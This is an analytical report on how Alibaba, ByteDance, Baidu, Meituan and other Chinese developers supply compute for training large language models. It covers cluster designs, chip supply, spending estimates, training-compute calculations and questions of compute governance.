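*Alibaba HPN* (2024), by Qian, Xi and fellow engineers at Alibaba Cloud, describes how the company builds a network for training. An ordinary cloud network carries millions of small streams of data and uses a fixed formula to assign each one to a route. With so many streams, the load evens out. Training instead produces a few enormous bursts, as the chips pool their corrections after each step. The formula can send two bursts down the same cable while another is empty, and every chip then has to wait for the slower transfer.

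The engineers used fewer layers of switches so that there would be fewer points where bursts of traffic could collide. Their design connects about 15,000 chips through two layers, while a conventional network of that size needs three. They also connected each server to two access switches, because a single failed switch could otherwise halt a job using thousands of chips. Alibaba had been running the network for more than eight months when the engineers published their paper.

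By 2024 Alibaba had a design in production that could support a frontier training run. The engineers didn't say which models Alibaba had trained on it or how many of these 15,000-chip blocks existed.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the size of the largest model in that generation, 235 billion parameters with 22 billion used for each token, and the amount of training text, 36 trillion tokens. It doesn't give the type or number of chips, the total chip-hours or the location. It gives chip-hours only for a small experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters, and doesn't name the chip used. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours, while training the small model to learn from a larger one took 1,800.

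Applying the usual rule to the model's size and number of training tokens gives an estimate of about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, nearly one and a half times as many as for DeepSeek-V3. At the speed DeepSeek reached on its H800s, that would take 3.9 million chip-hours, or 11 days on a full block of 15,000 chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 80 days. The run was therefore well within Alibaba's capacity, but this estimate doesn't show where it took place. The best outside clue about the chips is an analysis of the published weights, which suggests they were from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

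Alibaba's newer models are larger. Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Just holding a model of that size in memory during training takes more than 270 H200s.

### Does Alibaba train on T-Head chips?

T-Head began commercial use of its current AI processor, the Zhenwu M890, in 2026. Its successor, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Alibaba plans to mass-produce another chip, the J900, in 2028. The V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other chips at 1,200 gigabytes a second, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and 900 gigabytes a second. T-Head also claims that the V900 has three times the performance of the M890. These figures are good for training, which depends on memory and fast links, but they come from T-Head itself, and customers can't yet buy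 the chip.

T-Head has shipped 560,000 AI chips. That total probably includes its older Hanguang line, which it designed for inference, so it is a poor guide to how many could train a large model. More than 650 outside customers have used Zhenwu chips through Alibaba's cloud. The largest publicly known site with T-Head chips is a China Unicom data centre in Qinghai province, where state television footage from September 2025 listed 16,384 T-Head cards. That would be enough for a serious training run, but the footage didn't show what they were used for.

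Alibaba runs Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 inference for customers on M890 "supernodes", groups of chips connected by links fast enough for them to work almost as one very large chip.

Most of the evidence about training comes from Alibaba. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had been using its own chips to train smaller models since early that year. On 19 November 2026, Wu said that Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head chips. According to Yicai Global, he said in the same answer that he expected the chips to fully support ultra-large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027. If they don't fully support it yet, the work so far may consist of smaller models, post-training or the early part of a large run.

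It is also unclear which model Wu meant. Alibaba had formally launched Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so the "next generation" is probably Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, for which the company plans 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If so, his statement does not cover the chips used for any Qwen model already on sale. Wu did contrast the future with the past, when Alibaba relied mainly on chips bought from other companies, which fits the view that it trained its earlier flagships on Nvidia hardware.

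Wu expects T-Head chips to do most of Alibaba's training in 2027 and 2028, and T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. He said this days after the new American rule, while T-Head was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, so he had good reason to sound confident. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed a large T-Head training run. A prospectus for the share sale may provide better evidence, since it would normally show how much T-Head sells to Alibaba.

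### Checking a customer who is also the provider

Customer verification relies on the provider and the customer being different companies. The provider asks for documents, compares them with what it can see, and refuses or reports customers whose claims appear false. When Alibaba trains Qwen on its own machines, there is no outside customer to identify. The cloud's engineers know who is using the chips, and anyone with doubts about a training run would be raising them with a company whose chief executive wants the run finished.

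Alibaba could still require an internal safety review when its cloud staff reserve the thousands of chips that a large training run needs before it can start. The review would take little extra work, but management could drop it whenever it became inconvenient, and no outsider would learn of it.

Developers outside China pose the same problem. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so a rule requiring it to identify its cloud customers would not cover that training. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by requiring developers to report their own large training runs to the government. A separate requirement told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

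Any duty for Alibaba to report its large training runs would have to come from Beijing. China already requires companies to register generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public, but those rules mostly cover a finished model's output. Chinese regulators could add a reporting requirement, and Alibaba would have to comply, but the regulators would not have to share what they learned with anyone abroad.

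When other developers rent its machines, Alibaba does have customers to identify. The research firm Omdia put its share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1 per cent in 2025, so it may be able to see more Chinese training by other companies than any Western cloud provider can. But Alibaba still answers to Beijing. A foreign government could learn of a Qwen run from a cloud provider only if Alibaba leased the chips from another company abroad.

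## How does ByteDance supply Doubao and its Seed models with compute?

Like Alibaba, ByteDance develops its own models and runs a cloud, so it can train on machines its corporate group owns. But ByteDance is private, and most figures for its spending and chip purchases come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Its engineers have been more open, publishing several papers since 2024 about the clusters they train on.

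### Seed, Doubao and Volcano Engine

ByteDance founded Seed, its AI model research group, in 2023, according to The Business Times' *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung*. Seed's models run ByteDance's own products, chiefly Doubao, a chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, also sells them to other companies along with cloud services, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

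Seed's training has to compete for chips with the traffic from people using ByteDance's models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists a price of $0.47 per million input tokens for the strongest Seed2.0 model, about a quarter of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2. Low prices bring in a lot of traffic, and some of the chips that handle it could otherwise train models.

The recommendation systems behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, need chips too. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *MegaScale*, a paper on ByteDance's training system, that the company used its AI clusters for recommendation and image models as well as language models. Many jobs normally share a cluster, but a large language model can occupy all of it. Small experiments also use a lot of capacity. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 778,135 language-model training jobs on the company's platform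 over three months in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, and nearly all of them must have been small.

Unlike Alibaba, ByteDance does not publish financial accounts that could be used to estimate how much of its computing capacity goes to its own models. The reported spending figures combine all uses, so Seed's share is hard to estimate from them.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

The best-known figures for 2023 and 2024 cover chip purchases rather than total spending. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported in June 2023 that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips that year. Omdia estimated that the company bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. ByteDance did not confirm either figure.

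People familiar with the matter put ByteDance's 2025 capital spending at about $25 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. This is hard to reconcile with the first reports about 2026. Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) gives a lower figure, a preliminary budget of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), but calls it a significant increase on 2025. The two figures may cover different kinds of spending. In February 2026, a Reuters source cited by The Business Times described a budget of just over 160 billion yuan as AI-related procurement, a category that would exclude ordinary servers and buildings. The same source said that more than half would go on buying Nvidia chips and developing ByteDance's own.

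*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that ByteDance had raised its capital spending plan for 2026 by at least 25 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post's sources. The new plan was for more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Memory chips had become more expensive, so part of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing power.

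Bloomberg later reported that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026 and about $100 billion in 2027. One of its sources gave a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan for 2026, which is more than Alibaba originally planned to spend over three years. The sources warned that ByteDance revises its plans at least every quarter and that actual spending could be very different.

ByteDance could probably afford the higher figure. It made $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and it recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, 凤凰网科技 reports. If the second half is as profitable as the first, the year's profit and the loans would total $70 billion. It is less clear whether ByteDance could find enough good chips to spend that much on.

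### A training run on more than 10,000 chips

*MegaScale* is the best first-hand evidence that ByteDance has trained large language models on its own machines. Jiang and colleagues write that the company built dedicated clusters and used the MegaScale training system in its own data centres. In September 2023 the largest cluster had more than 10,000 Nvidia Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100.

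In a speed test, the engineers used MegaScale to train a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 of these chips, and the training used 55.2 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Megatron-LM, the open-source software on which they had built MegaScale, reached 41.2 per cent on the same number of chips. At MegaScale's speed, training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 170 trillion operations a second per chip, or 54 per cent of an A100's peak, which is consistent with the reported 55.2 per cent.

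The test measured speed and did not produce a finished model. But the MegaScale paper also describes a production run that used more than 10,000 chips for several weeks to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on several trillion tokens. If "several weeks" means three, and the chips worked at the speed of the test for 90 per cent of the time, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, which came out ten months after the paper.

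One faulty chip can stall a run of this kind. In MegaScale, a program on each server regularly sends a central controller status messages that include error logs and the amount of network traffic. Traffic follows much the same pattern in every training step, so a sudden drop suggests a fault even without a reported error. The controller alerts staff if traffic drops, and automatically starts a recovery if traffic stops, a server stops sending status messages, or a training process reports an abnormal state.

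To recover, the controller pauses the whole job and has every server test its internal connections and its links to its neighbours. It replaces the servers that fail and restarts from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a fault can destroy, but writing them to permanent storage is slow. MegaScale's chips instead copy their data into the server's main memory, which takes a few seconds, and resume training while another program moves the copy to storage.

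The production run restarted more than 100 times. The system found and fixed over 90 per cent of the faults automatically. Detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average, and the run then took up to 15 minutes to recover the lost progress.

Other faults slow a run without stopping it. About one server in 200 was noticeably slower than the rest, and since the whole job runs only as fast as its slowest machine, the engineers built a tool to find and remove such servers.

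### What do later Seed papers disclose?

Wan and colleagues describe two later production runs on a cluster of 9,600 Hopper chips. One trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters over three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion over one month. The new recovery software handled 175 faults and deliberate restarts in the longer run, about two a day, and 125 in the shorter one, about four a day. It kept the chips productive for up to 97 per cent of the time, compared with just over 90 per cent for MegaScale. Part of the gain came from keeping spare servers ready. The software also removes a whole group of suspect servers at once, so that thousands of chips don't sit idle while it looks for the faulty one.

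If all 9,600 chips had worked for the full three months at the speed DeepSeek reached on its H800s, the longer run would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That is probably too high, since ByteDance's runs typically start on fewer machines, according to Wan and colleagues. Still, ByteDance's cluster could support a much larger run than V3's.

Each of these Hopper chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, which matches the H100 and H800 but not the H20 or H200. If the cluster is in mainland China, its chips are most likely H800s, which Nvidia could sell there until October 2023. Jiang and colleagues mention that ByteDance was building large Hopper clusters around then.

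Wan and colleagues don't name the models they trained. They cite ByteDance's announcement of Doubao-1.5-pro when they mention the mixture-of-experts model, which suggests that it was Doubao-1.5-pro or a closely related model. But they also cite Meta's Llama 3 when they mention the 70-billion-parameter model, and there they mean only that the design is similar.

*MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that 1,440 Hopper chips trained a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 1.41 million tokens a second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about four months, so a company of ByteDance's size could run several such projects at once. The title of *ByteScale* (2025), also co-written by ByteDance engineers, gives a figure of more than 12,000 chips for training. *MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind most of ByteDance's large training jobs for models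 that handle images, sound or video as well as text. These jobs use up to thousands of chips.

### Beijing's limits and the turn to Chinese chips

In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Earlier official guidance had covered only the H20. In November, Reuters relayed a report that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Such a ban would not affect ByteDance's existing clusters, but it would push the company towards Chinese chips for any expansion on the mainland.

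Chinese companies have still obtained some Nvidia products despite the limits. Tom's Hardware lists the 6000D among the cards they were buying in 2026, and ByteDance received its first licensed H200s that August.

According to Feng's sources, ByteDance has given Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to please Beijing and partly to protect itself against political risk. In June 2026, it planned to buy at least 50,000 chips for inference from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, according to Chen (2026) in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*. Analysts cited by Liu (2026) in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* thought Iluvatar was the second-tier Chinese chipmaker best placed to gain from ByteDance's spending.

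ByteDance is also trying to design its own chips. It was hiring in earnest for this by 2022, and in 2024 Reuters reported that it was working on an AI processor with Broadcom, an American chip designer. In February 2026, Reuters' sources described a chip code-named SeedChip, which they said was also for inference. They said ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it and planned to make at least 100,000 that year, perhaps rising to 350,000 later. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

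By June, ByteDance was reportedly discussing AI chips with Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips (Constantin, 2026, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*). Bloomberg soon afterwards reported a deal for millions of Qualcomm chips to support AI agents. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reported that Qualcomm was also helping ByteDance with a general-purpose processor due in early 2027. None of these reports describes a chip for training Seed's models.

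### The order for RTX Pro cards

In late 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, which US rules still allow it to sell to China. The orders were worth more than $35 billion, at about $11,400 per card, according to the version of the report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The report doesn't give ByteDance's share. One source said that buyers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards across the three companies. Tom's Hardware expects deliveries to begin in the first quarter of 2027, so ByteDance would not have used these cards to train any model it has already released.

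Reuters' sources say the companies want the cards mainly for inference. The RTX Pro 5500 is less suited to training because it lacks NVLink and exchanges data with other cards through an ordinary expansion slot. The slot carries about 64 gigabytes a second, compared with about 450 for an H200 using NVLink.

Training needs the faster link because developers often split each layer of a large model across the eight chips in a server. Each chip does part of the calculation, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping this traffic inside a single server because there is so much of it.

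MegaScale's 175-billion-parameter test model shows how much the link matters. In a standard set-up, eight chips combine their results four times per layer for each batch of text. For one passage of 2,048 tokens, each layer's arithmetic takes about 7 milliseconds at the speed of a good Hopper chip. The four exchanges add less than 1 millisecond over NVLink, but about 5.5 milliseconds through the slot. Engineers can hide some of that time by calculating and sending at the same time, or divide the model in ways that need less traffic. The RTX card's slower arithmetic would also make the exchanges a smaller part of the total time, but the chips would still wait much longer than they do with NVLink.

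Inference avoids most of this traffic because the cards do not have to pool corrections with thousands of others. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on three RTX Pro 5500 cards with 84 gigabytes apiece. Tom's Hardware describes cards of this kind as useful mostly for simpler work such as prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill handles many tokens at once and depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The cards are less suited to generating the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory again for every new token, and the 5500's memory is less than a third as fast as an H200's.

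ByteDance has shown that it is possible to train models on cards without NVLink. Wan and colleagues tested their recovery software by training mixture-of-experts models with up to 256 billion parameters on 16,384 Nvidia L20 cards, which exchange data through PCIe slots at 30 gigabytes a second. They measured how quickly a job could restart and how much time checkpoints added, but not how fast the cards trained compared with Hopper chips. ByteDance used Hopper chips for the two production runs in the same paper.

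### Where did ByteDance train its models?

The training run described in *MegaScale* is the one we can most confidently say used capacity ByteDance owns. It probably took place in mainland China, though the paper does not give a location and ByteDance also has data centres abroad. We are less sure who owns the machines used for the two Hopper runs. Wan and colleagues call them ByteDance's production clusters, which suggests that ByteDance owns them, but they could include machines on a long lease.

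In November 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese companies typically lease the data centres abroad from non-Chinese owners. ByteDance did not comment, and the report doesn't show how much of ByteDance's training had moved abroad.

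Chinese technology companies may not send private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its own records, ByteDance must do that work in mainland China. This post-training usually needs far fewer chips than pre-training.

We cannot tell from this evidence which clusters ByteDance used for Seed2.0 or uses for the models it trains with MegaScale-Omni. The company could run the same software on Hopper chips it owns in China or on the Blackwell chips it can reportedly use in Malaysia.

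## How far have Baidu and others trained on Chinese chips?

Baidu has been designing AI processors for longer than Alibaba or ByteDance. It also runs a cloud and develops Ernie, a family of language models, so in principle it could train a frontier model on its own chips in its own data centres. In April 2025 it announced a cluster that looked large enough to do this. But its engineers' publications about training Ernie suggest that they used Nvidia hardware.

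### The Kunlun chips

Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip in 2018, and Samsung began mass-producing it in 2020. In 2021 Baidu released a second generation and moved the chip business into a separate company, Kunlunxin, in which it kept a majority stake. According to Chinese press reports, the third-generation chip, the P800, has a peak speed of about 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little more than an A100 and about a third of an H800.

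In February 2025 Baidu switched on a cluster of about 10,000 P800s, and by April it had one of 30,000. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told a developer conference in Wuhan that the larger cluster could train several models like DeepSeek's, with hundreds of billions of parameters, at once. He said it could instead let 1,000 customers fine-tune smaller models at the same time.

Li's claim is believable as far as raw speed goes. If the P800s did useful work at 30 per cent of their peak speed, 30,000 of them could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 days. At 10 per cent, they would need just over five weeks. But Li was telling people who might rent the cluster what it could do, and he didn't name a large model that Baidu had trained on it.

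The best evidence of training came in September 2025, when Baidu released Qianfan-VL, a group of models that read images and documents. Its engineers reported that they had trained all of them on P800s, with more than 5,000 chips working on a single job. They said the cluster ran at more than 90 per cent of the speed that perfect scaling would give. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, so Baidu can train a mid-sized model on its own chips. The same month, The Information reported that Baidu was experimenting with P800s to train new versions of Ernie.

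### Which hardware do the Ernie documents describe?

Baidu released the weights of ten ERNIE 4.5 models in mid-2025. The largest has 424 billion parameters and uses 47 billion for each token. According to TechNode (2025), Baidu reported that up to 47 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed went into the model's own calculations.

*ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, Baidu's instructions for outsiders who want to repeat the training of its 300-billion-parameter language model, specifies at least 96 Nvidia H800s. That is a minimum for fitting the model in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 4.8 terabytes during training, and 96 H800s hold 7.7. At the speed DeepSeek reached on V3, 96 chips would take more than two and a half years to train the model on, say, 10 trillion tokens, so Baidu must have used far more chips itself. The instructions show that Baidu had working pre-training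 code for this model on H800s, but they don't prove that it used H800s for its own training run.

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes Baidu's next, larger model, which has more than a trillion parameters, handles text, images, sound and video, and uses less than 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. The engineers don't name a chip in their account of the training system, but they report using DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia chips, to send tokens between experts on different servers. They also built a memory manager on a feature of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

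The memory manager is the stronger clue because the engineers tie it directly to pre-training. Training constantly reserves and releases blocks of a chip's memory, which scatters the free space, so a large request can fail even when enough memory is free in total. The CUDA feature lets a program treat scattered pieces as one continuous block, and Baidu's engineers list this among the techniques that made pre-training reliable when memory was tight. Some Chinese chipmakers offer software that imitates CUDA, so the clue isn't conclusive, but Nvidia hardware is the simplest explanation.

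The report also indicates that the cluster had at least 768 chips. The engineers divided the model's layers into 12 stages and spread the experts in each stage over 64 chips. They probably ran many copies of this arrangement side by side.

Baidu therefore most likely pre-trained both generations of Ernie on Nvidia chips and used the P800 for smaller models, fine-tuning and inference. If it had trained a flagship model on Kunlun chips, it would have had strong commercial reasons to advertise that, as it did with Qianfan-VL. Baidu may well have owned the Nvidia chips, since the Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had together ordered $5 billion worth. However, neither Ernie document gives the location or owner of the machines.

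### Tianchi systems and outside customers

In November 2025 Baidu announced two more chips. The M100, for inference, was due in early 2026, and the M300, for training and inference, was due in early 2027. Baidu also announced two systems that join many chips through fast links. The Tianchi 256, which connects 256 P800s, was due in the first half of 2026, and the Tianchi 512, with up to 512 chips, was due in the second half.

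Baidu said that a single Tianchi 512 could train a trillion-parameter model. The model would fit, since its 16 terabytes come to about 31 gigabytes per chip. But if the system uses P800s at 30 per cent utilisation, it would take about two years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. For pre-training, a developer would need to connect dozens of these systems, and the links between them would matter as much as the links inside them. One system would be more useful for fine-tuning.

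Kunlunxin also sells to other companies, which can install Kunlun servers in their own data centres without depending on an American chip designer or a cloud provider. In August 2025 it won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan for servers supplied to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Reuters' sources put Kunlunxin's revenue at about 2 billion yuan in 2024 and expected more than 3.5 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company filed confidentially for a share sale in Hong Kong.

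### Grading the other claims

Several other developers say they have trained models on Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's Ascends, but "trained" can refer to very different amounts of work. Full pre-training is the most demanding, followed by post-training and then inference. The operation counts below use six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Work claimed on Chinese chips | Pre-training operations |
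|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B | September 2024 | Full pre-training | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | Full pre-training | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image | January 2026 | Training that started from an existing language model | – |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | February 2026 | Inference | – |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | Full pre-training | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | July 2026 | Post-training | – |

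By this measure Huawei's run was about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Huawei's engineers reported training Pangu Ultra, a dense model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Dense models are simpler to train than mixtures of experts, but the next month Huawei reported training a mixture-of-experts version with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 per cent utilisation.

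Huawei sells the chips, so it has a strong interest in these results looking good. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, alleged that a smaller Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen rather than trained from scratch. Huawei denied this. The allegation doesn't concern the larger runs above, but it illustrates why a model's existence alone is weak evidence that its developer pre-trained it from scratch.

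iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in Hefei, had little choice. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2023 it built a cluster of about 10,000 Ascends with Huawei. It says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware. China Telecom, which is state-owned, also used Ascends for TeleChat2. Neither company's models have had the international standing of Qwen or DeepSeek, so they are better evidence that long runs on Ascends work than that such runs produce frontier models.

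Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that the US government blacklisted in January 2025, says it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. The model's main component has 9 billion parameters and began as one of Zhipu's earlier language models. According to some accounts, GLM-5 was also trained on Ascends, but Zhipu emphasised inference on Chinese chips in its launch announcement.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

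Meituan, a food-delivery company in Beijing, makes the strongest claim. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, attributes "the full training run" to "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, and a superpod resembles the supernodes in Alibaba's cloud. The run covered more than 35 trillion tokens, so it used slightly more training compute than DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

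Meituan didn't name the chipmaker, but Shen (2026) notes in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that the company mentioned using Huawei's Collective Communication Library, software that passes data between Ascend chips. The hardware was therefore almost certainly Huawei's. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reported that the cluster had more than 50,000 chips and that outsiders could not yet download the model to check it. Meituan has since published the weights.

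Meituan's figures are fairly consistent. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) gives a steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, and the run would take about five weeks at that speed. Fifty thousand chips working for five weeks is 1.75 million chip-days. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which matches if the run was slower at first.

These figures also imply that each chip worked slowly. Spreading 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations over 2 million chip-days gives about 60 trillion useful operations a second per chip, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek got from its H800s. That is hard to reconcile with the utilisation of more than 30 per cent that xyzlabs reports second-hand in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, unless the chips peaked at only about 200 trillion operations a second. Perhaps Meituan used weaker Ascends, counted each half of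 a two-part chip separately, or included time spent on tests and restarts. The rule of six also leaves out some of the arithmetic for very long texts.

Meituan's previous large model makes the claim more credible. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says the company trained a 560-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the system available 98.48 per cent of that time. So its engineers had already managed a run about a third as large. They served that model to users on H800s.

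LongCat-2.0 was also close to the frontier when it came out, at least in programming. Meituan measured its score at 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software. The published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were 58.6 and 69.2. No outsider appears to have confirmed which chips Meituan used, but the model is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company can pre-train a near-frontier model without Nvidia. Meituan calls the machines "domestic computing clusters" but doesn't say in its model card who owns them.

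### Post-training DeepSeek V4-Pro in Shenzhen

Around the same time, a research group that included Huawei said it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The number came from Shenzhen's city government, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The publication was sceptical because the announcement included no benchmarks, running time or measure of efficiency.

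Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of the group's members, supplied some of this in *SLAI T-Rex*, published in July 2026. Starting with open-source training software, they raised utilisation from 11.67 to 34.22 per cent. They adjusted all of the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning methods that need less computing power leave most of them fixed.

The engineers wanted to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries. They first trained it on more text about the subject, then on worked examples, of which they had prepared about 10,000. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

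None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, since engineers can load finished weights onto any chip with enough memory and suitable software. The Shenzhen group's first stage, called "continued pre-training", also started from DeepSeek's finished model. Even if each of the 10,000 examples were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would cover 100 million tokens, about 1/330,000 of the 33 trillion in DeepSeek's pre-training.

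A cluster of 1,000 chips would also have been too small for V4-Pro's original pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* doesn't give the 910C's peak speed, but hardware settings in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) imply about 600 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed and 34.22 per cent utilisation, pre-training would take about 18 months on 1,000 chips, or about five weeks on 16,000 if the engineers could maintain that utilisation on the larger cluster.

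### Why is training on Ascends difficult?

According to August 2025 reports recounted by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. The reports blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.

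*SLAI T-Rex* reports that communication took 52.2 per cent of the chips' running time. The links were not the main cause, since sending tokens between experts accounted for only 14.5 per cent of the communication time. The engineers credit the superpod's fast connections for this.

Much of the rest came from a shortage of memory. Each processor in their system has 64 gigabytes, so a simple arrangement had to split every layer across four processors, which constantly exchanged partial results. The engineers found a way to split the attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text, across only two. They also kept the optimiser's data (the running averages used to calculate each correction) in the server's main memory and fetched it in chunks. The system loaded each chunk while the processor worked on the previous one, so little time was lost.

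Memory speed is a separate problem from memory size. Adding two 16-bit numbers means reading four bytes and writing two. The 910C can move about 3.2 trillion bytes a second, enough for roughly 0.5 trillion such additions, which is less than a thousandth of its peak speed. An H100's memory is only slightly faster, so it has the same problem. Programmers get around it by fusing operations, doing several steps on a number while it is still inside the processor. Nvidia's users have built up a large stock of fused routines for common models, but the Shenzhen engineers had to write many of theirs. In a single training step, they counted 206,503 separate small programs running on the chips, many of which mostly moved or converted data.

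New model designs widen the software gap. DeepSeek's V4 uses sparse attention, in which the model looks back at selected parts of a text instead of all of it. On the Ascends, calculating the corrections for this component took 16.9 per cent of computing time, though the arithmetic units it used were busy for less than a tenth of that time. The engineers built an AI agent to rewrite code like this component's, test it on the chip and keep the faster versions. Someone has to repeat this work whenever a developer changes the design, and the new model runs slowly on Ascends until they do.

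Weaker chips mean larger clusters, which make failures harder to manage. If, for illustration, each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 2,048 would have a failure about every 21 hours, and one of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. Meituan cut its daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent, according to 杨, partly through software that could continue with fewer chips and recover automatically. Its engineers also checked that the same calculation gave bit-for-bit identical results, since a chip that makes small errors without crashing can spoil weeks of training before anyone notices.

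### Supply and demand in 2026

Even a developer that has solved these problems still has to get enough chips. According to press estimates for 2026, Huawei will supply 1.6 million AI chips, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million together, and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, 300,000. The estimates put total supply from Chinese designers at up to 3.5 million chips, including about 1 million made overseas, and demand at more than 5 million. Chinese designers would therefore leave demand for at least 1.5 million chips unmet. The overseas supply is also at risk because US rules can restrict what foreign factories make for Chinese customers.

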